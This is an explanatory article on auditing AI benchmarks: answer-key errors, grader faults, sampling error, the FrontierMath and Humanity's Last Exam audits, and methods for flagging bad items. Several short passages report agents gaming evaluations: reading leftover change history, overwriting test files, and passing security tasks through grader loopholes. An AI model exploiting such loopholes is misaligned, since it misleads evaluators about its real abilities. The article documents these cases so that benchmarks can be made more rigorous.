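# Checking an AI evaluation before trusting its scores

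## What an evaluation score depends on

An evaluation of an AI system is a test. Someone gives the system a set of questions or tasks, grades its responses by a set rule, and usually reports the share that passed. Researchers call such a test a benchmark when it is published. AI companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and government institutes run evaluations to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

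The score depends on the test as well as the system. If an answer key is wrong or a grading program is too strict, the score changes, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell why. Checking an evaluation means finding such faults before anyone reads the score. This includes checking whether the questions are sound, whether the answers had leaked, whether the grading is right, and what the lowest and highest attainable scores are.

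### From one task to a percentage

Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, contains a typical example. An AI agent (a language model that can use tools and act over many steps) must fix a login system that has a security hole when the password field is empty. The evaluation then runs several checks, including two small test programs that try the repaired software with an empty password and with a missing one.

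The instructions and the success criterion together form one item. An evaluation may have a few dozen items or many thousands, and the full set, with its answer keys, is the corpus. An answer key is the reference for grading, such as the right number for a math problem, the right label for a picture, or here the behavior that the repaired software should show. The instructions themselves can be faulty. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, which found that an item could ask for a script without naming a file path, even though the tests looked for the script in one particular place. A competent agent can fail such an item, which lowers the score. Instructions can also raise the score by giving too much away, for example when the bug report includes the corrected line of code.

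The score also depends on the harness, the program that sets up the task, runs the agent, calls the grader and adds up the results. Each attempt should start from a clean copy of the project. Anthropic found that in some of its internal evaluations, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project's change history from earlier attempts, which raises the score. If the machine runs short of memory, scores fall, and this tends to affect many attempts at once. The environment can also misreport what happened. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) documents a benchmark in which the agent receives confirmation of a change that never took place. The grader relies on the same confirmation, so an agent can get credit for an action that had no effect.

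A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it as an agent. The agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. A scaffold that stops the agent after too few steps lowers the score. Contamination, meaning that the model was exposed to the test items or their answers before or during the test, raises it. In the login example, the real repair might have been in the model's training data.

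When the agent stops, it leaves an outcome, in this case the changed code. The outcome is different from the agent's own account of its work. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

The grader marks the outcome correct or wrong. It may be a test suite, a text comparison, a language model or a person. The last two use judgment and are called judges. Suppose the agent's repair blocks empty passwords but still accepts a password made of a single space. Neither test checks for that, so the repair passes. This is a false acceptance, a wrong response marked correct, and it raises the score. A grader can also mark a correct response wrong, which is called a false rejection and lowers the score. In an example from Anthropic, a grader penalized "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

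The harness then computes the percentage, which depends partly on how it treats crashed attempts. Counting them as failures lowers the score, but leaving them out can raise it if the crashes happen mostly on hard items.

These errors can partly cancel, which makes them harder to notice. For example, a grader might reject 10 percent of correct responses and accept 20 percent of wrong ones. An agent that actually solves 60 items out of 100 then gets 54 of those accepted, plus 8 of its 40 wrong answers, for a score of 62. That is close to the correct score, although 14 verdicts are wrong. But an agent that solves 90 scores 83, and one that solves 20 scores 34, so a true gap of 70 points appears as 49.

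Real faults can be much larger than this. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found overly strict number matching, ambiguous instructions, and tasks with random results that no one could reproduce exactly. After fixes and a switch to a less constrained scaffold, the score rose to 95 percent. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the gain came from the scaffold. The initial score was also a low one for the company's own model, which developers have more reason to investigate than a surprisingly high one.

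Many of these faults are mismatches between parts that look fine separately. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an agent task as a coupled system, in which the written instructions, the grading scripts and the environment have to agree. Reading the instructions alone would not have revealed the file path problem.

### Reliability, validity and sampling error

A grader is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time it grades the same response, and valid if that verdict is right. The two password tests are perfectly reliable, but they accept the single-space bug every time. A language model used as a judge may be less consistent. Reliability is necessary, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of what it should measure.

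A score also depends on how consistent the agent is. Even with a flawless grader, an agent may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, and the evaluation should capture this inconsistency. An agent that succeeds on 75 percent of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42 percent of the time.

Then there is sampling error. The items in a corpus are usually a sample from a much larger set of questions that someone could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on these particular questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on similar questions in general). Two models may differ significantly on the first and not on the second. For a simple pass-or-fail test with n independent items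 and a pass rate of p, the standard error of generalized accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction. With 100 items and a score of 60 percent, the interval runs from roughly 50 to 70. With 1,000 items it runs from 57 to 63.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) argues for reporting this uncertainty routinely. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, which found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

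Error bars don't account for a bad grader. The weak agent in the earlier example actually solves 20 percent of items but scores 34 percent. With 10,000 items, it would still score 34 percent, give or take one point. Adding items reduces sampling error but not grading error, so a large flawed benchmark can look more trustworthy than a small sound one. Even with a perfect grader and perfect items, a score still has sampling error.

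### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, reduced the validity of an agent evaluation to two conditions. Task validity means that a system can solve a task if and only if it has the target skill. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the system if and only if it solved the task. When both conditions hold, a system passes if and only if it has the skill.

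Each "if and only if" can break in either direction:

| Condition | Break that raises the score | Break that lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | A system without the skill can succeed. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent can overwrite the test files. | A system with the skill cannot succeed. In WebArena, rate limits on the test websites blocked agents. |
| Outcome validity | The grader passes a failed attempt. In SWE-bench Verified, incomplete tests accept some faulty repairs. | The grader fails a successful attempt. A program that looks for the word "Answer:" may miss a correct solution in another layout. |

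The conditions apply to the benchmark, regardless of how current agents behave on it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) gives the example of AutoLab, a benchmark with 24 tasks that had exploitable routes to a score. Several agents completed such tasks through genuine work. That is evidence about those runs, but other agents could still use the exploitable routes.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns the two conditions into ten checks on task validity and twenty on outcome validity. Only the outcome checks that suit a benchmark's grading method apply to it. Another thirteen checks cover reporting, such as whether the developers give confidence intervals. To build the checklist, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies had used or that had won academic awards, along with problems that other researchers had documented. They then assessed ten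 open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each check passed, and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

A single failed check is enough to include a benchmark in those totals, so they don't separate minor flaws from serious ones. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, is among the seven with task-validity flaws only because its prompt leaves out the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer, where an agent could score 100 percent without solving anything, counts the same. The conditions are also hard to separate in practice. Zhu and colleagues introduce τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, as their example of broken task validity because an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of its airline tasks. But in their detailed assessment, τ-bench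 passes all ten task-validity checks, and the fault appears under outcome validity. The checklist seems more useful for finding possible flaws than for ranking benchmarks. Revisions made since the ten assessments may also have fixed some of the faults.

Benchmark developers have started using the checklist on their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist's three parts to a new benchmark of scientific agents and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap.

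Zhu and colleagues also tried the checklist on *CVE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that several of them had helped build. It tests whether agents can exploit real, critical security holes in web applications. Some tasks involve attacking a database whose contents the attacker cannot see directly. The attacker sends a query that makes the database pause if a guess about the data is correct, then times the reply. The original grader searched the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP. But a command can appear in the log without running, for instance when it follows a false condition, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP almost anywhere in a query. The new grader requires the agent to extract data from a specific column.

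The other main fault concerned attacks in which the agent must make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server, so agents could pass by connecting to it themselves. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang write in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that they became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o, a relatively weak model for this purpose, kept succeeding at a fairly complex task. They changed the server to accept traffic only from the web application.

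The database repair affected nine tasks and cut agents' success rates by up to 32.5 percentage points. The server repair affected three tasks and cut them by up to 10 points. These results are the basis for the paper's headline result that the checklist reduced overestimation by 33 points. That figure probably refers to the database tasks alone, because it is too large to describe the whole benchmark. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, so nine of them could change the overall score by at most 22.5 points, and in the original paper the best agent framework solved only up to 13 percent. The error on the database tasks was still large enough to make their old scores nearly useless.

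### Where these checks come from

Most of these ideas are already familiar outside AI. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and traits, have long analyzed exams question by question: if strong students miss a question as often as weak ones, the answer key may be wrong or the wording confusing. AI researchers now borrow their methods, including item response theory, a family of statistical models of ability and question difficulty that *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies to 56 benchmarks. Laboratory scientists test one control sample known to contain a substance and another known not to, and distrust the whole run if either result is wrong. The checklist's equivalents are a known correct solution, which should pass, and a do-nothing agent, which should fail. In machine learning, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*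 (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) was a well-known early warning. It examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, using an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and crowd workers to review them. On average, at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong, and about 6 percent were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models in the two test sets where the researchers tried it. But larger models reproduced the labeling mistakes more often than smaller ones did, so a moderately higher error rate would have ranked a worse model first.

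### What the checks leave open

Task validity is defined relative to a target skill, which someone has to choose. A benchmark can pass every check on its tasks and grading and still test something that matters little in use. The usual terms for this are construct validity, whether a test measures the concept it is meant to, and external validity, whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones. Both terms appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies. The guidance tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose a benchmark.

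Bean, Hafner and colleagues report in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that about half of the papers in their review of more than four hundred benchmarks did not clearly define what they meant to measure. They compare this to judging intelligence by how fast someone finishes a sudoku. Even if the puzzle is flawless and the timing exact, the result is weak evidence of intelligence.

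Coverage is a related problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities of concern under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6 percent concerned the tendency to make things up. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had none. An auditor could correct every faulty question in that collection without learning anything about those three capabilities.

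## Whether the questions and answer keys are right

An item is defective if passing or failing it gives little evidence about a system's ability. The fault may be in the question, the answer key, or a mismatch between them. Some defects lower scores by making capable systems fail, and others raise scores by letting systems pass without the skill.

### Kinds of defective items

The most obvious defect is a wrong answer key. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems from the research organization Epoch AI, had one in its small public set. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem was misstated. Several models answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written, but the key gave the answer to the problem the author had meant to ask. Such an item lowers the scores of systems that can solve it. A wrong key can also raise a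 system's score if the system makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. The larger models in the study by Northcutt and colleagues benefited from this.

Ambiguous wording is harder to spot. Suppose a question asks how many ways there are to write 5 as a sum of two positive whole numbers. The answer is 2 if 1 + 4 and 4 + 1 count as the same sum, and 4 if they don't. A system that can do the math passes only if it picks the author's reading. Ambiguous questions lower scores on average, but by a different amount for each system, so they also add noise to comparisons.

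Sometimes a question leaves out an assumption. For example, an author might ask for the smallest integer whose square is greater than 50 and give 8 as the key, meaning the smallest positive integer. As written, the question has no answer, because negative integers such as −100 also qualify and there is no smallest one. Many systems would assume the integer must be positive and answer 8, so the effect on the average score may be small. But a more careful system that points out the problem would be marked wrong.

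Other items are impossible to answer. For example, a geometry question may ask for the shaded area in a figure that the system never receives. Every system should fail such an item, which lowers all scores equally. If a system passes, it has probably seen the answer before.

Finally, some answers are easy to guess. A problem can require pages of work and still have the answer 0 or 1. Correct guesses raise scores, especially those of weak systems. FrontierMath's developers tried to prevent this by asking for large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so that a guess had less than a 1 percent chance of being right on each problem.

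The overall effect of wrong keys and impossible items is easy to estimate. If a share *d* of the items cannot be passed by correct work, and a system solves a share *a* of the others, its score is

*a*(1 − *d*)

With *d* at 42 percent, a system that solves 90 percent of sound problems scores 52, and one that solves 70 percent scores 41. The better system still comes first, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 11. A system that solves 2 percent scores 1.2, and nobody would notice the difference. These defects therefore do little visible harm while a benchmark is too hard for current systems, but much more once systems improve.

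### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath began with more quality control than many benchmarks have. Epoch AI developed it with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). OpenAI supported the work financially. The problems had to be new and unpublished, with answers that a program could check. Other experts then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

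Epoch AI also had a random subsample of the problems reviewed a second time, and about 1 in 20 needed correction. Besiroglu and colleagues called this comparable to the error rate in ImageNet, and planned more expert review and larger rewards for reporting errors. None of the six models they tested solved more than 2 percent of the problems.

Epoch AI's estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath stayed low for more than a year. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the estimate from the original release as 7 percent, counting fatal ambiguities in the problem statement and faults in the key or the grading program. At that point, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent of problems. It cautiously assumed 10 percent when it forecast how high scores could go.

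In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. One problem had a faulty grader, and regrading the old answers showed that five versions of OpenAI's models had solved it. The other had an error in its statement. Epoch AI corrected the error and reran every model that had scored above 10 percent on Tier 4, but only two solved the corrected problem. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so each correction could change a model's score by about two percentage points.

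In a May 11, 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that a much larger, AI-assisted audit had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on June 12. The totals below come from the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* and the size of the original benchmark.

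| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The hardest problems were no more likely to have errors than the others, but their errors were harder to repair. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 defective problems in Tier 4, compared with 5 of 128 in the lower tiers.

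Epoch AI has published little about how it found the errors. A third of 350 is about 117 problems, and version 2 corrected or removed 147. So Epoch AI must have found roughly 30 of the defective problems after the May notice, and more than that if the human reviewers rejected some of the flags. Neither the notice nor the change log names the AI models used, gives the number of false flags, or divides the errors into types, so it's unclear how much of the work the AI models did.

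Still, it makes sense that AI could help in 2026 and not in 2024. When a model solves under 2 percent of the problems, it disagrees with nearly every key, right or wrong, so its disagreement is almost worthless as a warning. If it solves 87 percent of sound problems and 42 percent of the corpus is defective, about 85 percent of its disagreements with the key point to a defect. (This assumes that it never matches a wrong key.)

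Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), described the faults as "small but critical errors." All scores were higher on version 2 and the ranking of models stayed similar, as one would expect if the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, scoring 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. If all the defects had made problems impossible to pass, a model of that ability would have scored only about 50 percent on version 1.

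Higher scores don't prove that every correction was right, though. If reviewers look mainly at items where strong models disagree with the key, they will fix the wrong keys that lowered those models' scores and miss the wrong keys that match the models' answers. Scores then rise even if the remaining errors favor the models. A full human review protects against this if the reviewers also work through the problems that nobody flagged. Epoch AI called its human review thorough but didn't say whether it covered those problems.

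### Estimating a defect rate from a sample

The early estimate of 1 in 20 came from a sample, and an estimate from a small sample can be far from the true rate. Suppose second reviewers check 35 problems and find errors in two. The observed rate is 5.7 percent, or about 1 in 20. The usual formula for a standard error gives a 95 percent interval from −2 to 13 percent, but an error rate can't be negative. With so few errors, it's better to calculate the interval directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors.

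The upper limit is the defect rate *p* at which a sample of 35 would contain two errors or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁵ + 35*p*(1 − *p*)³⁴ + 595*p*²(1 − *p*)³³ = 0.025

The three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two errors. The solution, about 19 percent, is the upper limit. A similar calculation gives a lower limit of 0.7 percent. So two errors in 35 problems are compatible with anything from a nearly clean benchmark to one where almost a fifth of the problems are wrong. Five errors in 100 problems would narrow the interval to between 1.6 and 11 percent.

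Even if a reviewer finds no errors in a sample, the benchmark may still contain some. If a share *p* of the items is defective, the probability that *n* random items are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 35 clean items, the defect rate could still be more than 8 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it is below 1 percent would take about 300 clean items, nearly the whole of FrontierMath.

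These calculations assume that the sample is random and that the reviewers recognize every error. The first assumption is fairly easy to satisfy, but the second is much more doubtful when a single problem can take an expert several days.

### Why the early estimate was so low

Chance can't explain the gap between 5 and 42 percent. If 42 percent of the problems were defective, the probability of finding two or fewer defective ones in a random sample of 35 would be about 2 in a million. Even in a sample of 20, the probability of finding at most one would be about 3 in 10,000.

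The benchmark grew after the first estimate. A November 2024 version had 180 problems, and the complete version 1 had 350. A small decline in quality among the added problems could have contributed to the higher later estimate, but it seems very unlikely that the added problems explain the whole increase. If only 5 percent of the first 180 were defective, about 80 percent of the 170 added later would have to be.

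A change in the definition of an error doesn't look like the main cause either. In 2024, Epoch AI counted any error that required correction, which is a broad standard. The 7 percent estimate was for problems with fatal ambiguities or with faults in the key or the grading program. In 2026, Epoch AI referred to "fatal" and "critical" errors, which sounds at least as strict. Some of the 135 corrections may have been clarifications, but these seem unlikely to account for most of the difference, especially since the corrections raised all the scores.

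The remaining explanation, and probably the main one, is that the second reviewers missed errors. If reviewers catch only a share *s* of the real errors and never flag a correct item, the observed defect rate is the true rate multiplied by *s*. To turn 42 percent into 5.7 percent, *s* must be about 14 percent, so the second reviewers would have caught about one error in seven. Allowing for sampling error, they would still have missed more than half of the errors at the upper limit of 19 percent.

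Such a low detection rate is plausible for problems this hard. Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Solving a problem from scratch is the most reliable check, but reading the author's solution and looking for mistakes takes much less time. A reader can easily accept the same wrong step the author did if the argument seems plausible. And since the grader checks only the final answer, a single mistake in the solution is enough to make the key wrong. For example, if a solution has 27 steps and each is right with 98 percent probability, the final answer is right only 58 percent of the time.

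Errors are even harder to find because Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private, so few outsiders can check them. It does this to prevent models from learning the answers in training. In the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader noticed that the first public sample problem contained a nonsensical formula. The problem's author confirmed the error, and Epoch AI's public version now has a corrected formula.

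Evaluators can estimate how many errors their reviewers miss by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find. They can also have two people review the same items independently and compare the results, much as ecologists estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 errors, the other finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The second reviewer caught 4 of the first one's 10, or 40 percent. If the second reviewer's 8 errors are also 40 percent of all the errors, the estimated total is 20, although the two reviewers together found only 14. The real total is likely to be higher, because both reviewers tend to miss subtle errors.

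### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as an error, as they did with Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in 2025. Experts from many academic fields contributed its 2,500 questions, which the organizers hoped would stay difficult for AI after other benchmarks had become too easy.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI agents for scientific research, examined the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported that published literature directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7 percent of the answers. One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key gives oganesson. But researchers have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, and each lasted about a millisecond. Oganesson may also be neither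 noble nor a gas, because theory predicts that it is fairly reactive and solid at room temperature.

FutureHouse had its literature-search agent check the questions, then asked human experts to assess 150 of them. The experts found direct support in the literature for about half of the answers. For another 19 percent, the right answer depended on assumptions or opinions. A stricter auditor might also call these defective because the questions don't specify the assumptions, which would raise the defect rate to almost half.

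The margin of 3.7 points is only one standard error for a sample of 150, so a 95 percent interval would be about twice as wide, from 22 to 37 percent.

In their own check, the benchmark's developers asked experts to review questions from biology, chemistry and health, and found that the experts disagreed with the answer key about 18 percent of the time. This is a different test from FutureHouse's. An expert may accept an answer that a recent paper contradicts, or reject one because of a specialized exception. FutureHouse also used a different set of questions, which left out health and any question with an image. Both groups had an interest in the result, since FutureHouse was demonstrating its own literature agent and the developers were defending their benchmark.

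Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because 18 percent is three standard errors below FutureHouse's figure. The choice of standard probably matters more. But even at the lower estimate, almost one question in five has a doubtful key, which is far too many for comparing two models that are a few points apart.

The way the organizers chose questions made errors more likely. They sent a question to human reviewers only if leading language models had failed it. This removes easy questions, but it also favors defective ones, because a model that answers correctly will usually be marked wrong when the key is wrong. About 13,000 of some 70,000 submissions passed this filter. If just 5 percent of the submissions had wrong keys, nearly all of those 3,500 questions would pass, and they would make up 27 percent of the questions that reached the reviewers.

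More generally, suppose that a share *d* of submissions is defective, that models fail all of those, and that they fail a share *f* of the sound ones. The defective share after the filter is

*d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*f*)

As models improve, *f* falls and the defective share rises. If *d* is 5 percent, the defective share is 10 percent when models fail half of the sound questions and 34 percent when they fail a tenth. A developer who uses a stronger model to select harder questions therefore also needs better human review.

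The review instructions for Humanity's Last Exam allowed reviewers to skip a full check of the question writer's reasoning if it would take more than five minutes. That rule is practical when there are thousands of submissions, but an outsider couldn't verify many of the questions that remained in the exam in that time.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) attempts to repair the whole benchmark. Experts, with additional checks by language models, reviewed each question and its answer, and about a quarter of the 2,500 items passed unchanged. Experts revised a little under half, with two working independently on each repair before a final decision. The rest, just over a quarter, went into a separate set with notes on what was uncertain.

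The reviewers couldn't settle the uncertain items, and many of those keys may be right, so the results don't show that three-quarters of the original benchmark was wrong. The change in scores gives a better idea of how much was wrong. Seven leading models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and 30 to 40 points on the items where the original question or key was wrong. If nearly all of the improvement came from those items, they made up about a quarter of the questions, which is between FutureHouse's estimate and the benchmark team's.

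Leaving out the uncertain set makes grading more reliable but may remove some of the most specialized questions, since those are the hardest to verify. Keeping it preserves the range of subjects, but some correct answers will be marked wrong. Reporting separate scores for the uncertain set and the remaining questions avoids having to choose, and shows whether the ranking of models depends on questions that experts can't settle.

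## How flawed items are found in large test sets

Experts can check every question in a benchmark of a few hundred items, but this is harder for larger ones. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Auditors therefore use automated methods to pick out suspicious items, and experts review only those. Some methods flag items with odd patterns in models' results, and others use a language model to check each item for faults.

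### Odd patterns in models' results

The statistical method starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Each cell is 1 if the model passed the item and 0 if it failed. The auditor then compares each column with the models' scores on all the other items. As in an exam for students, an item is suspicious if strong models fail it and weak ones pass it.

Take an invented table with six models and five items:

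| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score on items 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose item 5 asks what a $10,000 car is worth after two years if it loses 10 percent of its value each year. The right answer is $8,100, but the item's author subtracted $1,000 twice and put $8,000 in the key. The three weaker models make the same mistake and are marked correct.

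The correlation between an item and the rest of the test is

*r* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s*

Here *p* is the share of models that passed the item, *M*₁ is their average score on the other items, *M*₀ is the average for the models that failed it, and *s* is the standard deviation of those scores across all models. For item 5, *p* is 0.5, *M*₁ is 1, *M*₀ is 3.33 and *s* is 1.34, which gives a correlation of −0.87.

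The same calculation gives 0.54, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16 for items 1 to 4. All are positive, but some are low because item 5 counts as part of "the rest." Without item 5, the values are 0.54, 0.71, 0.30 and 0.44. A bad item can therefore make good ones look worse, so it helps to repeat the calculation after removing the worst items.

Results from six models are too few to prove much, though. If three of the six passed an item purely by luck, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that they were the three weakest. In a benchmark with 1,000 such items, about 50 would look as bad as item 5.

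*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) gives a formal reason to suspect items that correlate negatively with the total score. Benchmark developers usually report a model's average score as if it summarized everything the results reveal about ability. If it does, each item must correlate positively with the total score, apart from chance. But some tests measure more than one thing. For example, a safety test might include harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. A model that refuses everything does well on the first group and badly on the second, so sound items could also correlate negatively.

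Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. They ranked items by their average correlation with the other items and had people review the 50 most suspicious ones in each benchmark. Two physicians reviewed the medical tests, for example, and a native speaker reviewed a Thai one. Precision, the share of flagged items that really are flawed, was 84 percent (42 of 50) on one benchmark and lower on the others.

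One of the nine was GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. An earlier review had marked 88 of 997 items as invalid, and the new method helped find 16 more. Some answer keys were calculated as if percentage growth or depreciation were a fixed amount per year, as in the car example. Other faults were in the grading, such as an item where the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The table of ones and zeros records only the grader's verdicts, so a low correlation could come from either a wrong key or an overly strict grader.

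These faults can change rankings a lot. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterward. Strong models get similar, high scores on an easy test, so a few wrongly marked answers can move one of them many places. The jump was probably due as much to the closeness of the scores as to the flaws in the items.

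The method improved with more models, and with models from more organizations, since models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. They also tried three related statistics on GSM8K, and each missed a different set of the known invalid items. An auditor who flags every item that any of the three picks out will therefore find more errors, but also have more false alarms to review.

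### What item response theory adds

A correlation is a single number, and it can be low for several reasons. If only two of 80 models pass an item, for example, its correlation with the rest may be weak even though the key is right and the question is simply hard. Item response theory separates difficulty from other properties by fitting a curve to each item. In its four-parameter version, the probability that a model passes is

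*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The model's ability is *θ*, and the other letters describe the item. Its difficulty is *b*, and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The floor, *c*, is the chance that a very weak model passes, such as 25 percent with four options. The ceiling, *d*, is the chance that an extremely strong model passes. A hard but sound item has a high *b* and a *d* near 1. If the answer key is wrong, even the best models don't match it, so *d* is low.

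Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a test for wrong keys. They fitted a curve to each item twice, first with the ceiling fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the item if the second curve fit better. The second curve describes items where stronger models are less likely to match the key, such as item 5 in the invented table.

On a four-option item with *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25, a strong model with an ability of 1 has a 91 percent chance of passing under the first curve and a 3 percent chance under the second. A weak model with an ability of −1 has chances of 34 and 22 percent. A failure by the strong model is therefore about 11 times as likely under the second curve as under the first. For the weak model, the ratio is only 1.2, so most of the evidence comes from strong models.

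Land and Bikel used 114 models and seven benchmarks, four of which require choosing the best of two or more responses instead of giving a factual answer. They first estimated the models' abilities from items whose results agreed with the overall ranking, then held those estimates fixed while fitting each item, so that bad items couldn't distort the scale. The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items. Of these, 81 percent were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the items it didn't flag.

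GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, made those judgments instead of human experts. It read the arguments of models on both sides and decided whether each key was right. This is somewhat circular, because the method flags items where strong models reject the key, and GPT-5.4 is a strong model. Land and Bikel found that removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models left the ranking of suspicious items almost unchanged, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out biases the models share.

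The method also produces false alarms when a wrong answer is especially tempting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it flagged 6 of 165 items. Land and Bikel assumed the answer keys for these items were correct, since experts had written and validated them. On such items, weak models seem to guess almost randomly, while stronger ones choose the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong key produces the same pattern, so someone has to review a flagged item before changing it.

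Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models' answers differ from the answer key is much simpler and did nearly as well. Of the top 200 items, 91.5 percent were mislabeled, compared with 95 percent for the curve-fitting method. The number of models may matter more than the choice of method. With all 114 models, the curve-fitting method had a precision of 98 percent among its top 100 items. This fell to 90 percent with 29 models and 71 percent with seven.

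Neither method can use an item on which every model gets the same result. Land and Bikel excluded 1,685 such items before fitting the curves. Every general-purpose model had rejected the key on 27 of them, which is suspicious, so Land and Bikel inspected those by hand. But if every model accepts a wrong key, the results contain no sign of a problem.

### Audits by language models

Statistics can show that the results on an item are unusual, but a person still has to work out why. Statistical methods also require results from dozens of models, which a new benchmark doesn't have. A language model can instead read the item itself, as in the AI-assisted audit of FrontierMath.

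Stanford AI Lab describes a simple way to screen items with a language model. The model receives the question, the answer key and several example responses. It decides whether the item is valid, names the type of any fault, and gives a short reason for a person to check. OpenAI's o1 model reviewed the first 100 items of GSM8K this way, with a precision of 98 percent. About 30 of the 100 were invalid, but nearly all of those had grading faults, such as treating "$7.00" and "$7" as different answers. These faults are fairly easy to recognize, so the result may not carry over to subtle errors in hard questions.

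Agent tasks have more parts to compare. The tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* gives a language model the instructions, the reference solution, the grading script and a description of the environment. The model works out what the task requires, then traces the reference solution and the grading script line by line, looking for contradictions. In one task, the instructions named a heart recording with 1,000 measurements per second, but the reference solution read a different file with 100 per second. In another, the instructions required chemical formulas in a text notation, but the grading script checked for drug names. Several rounds of human review had missed both faults, which the benchmark's developers later confirmed.

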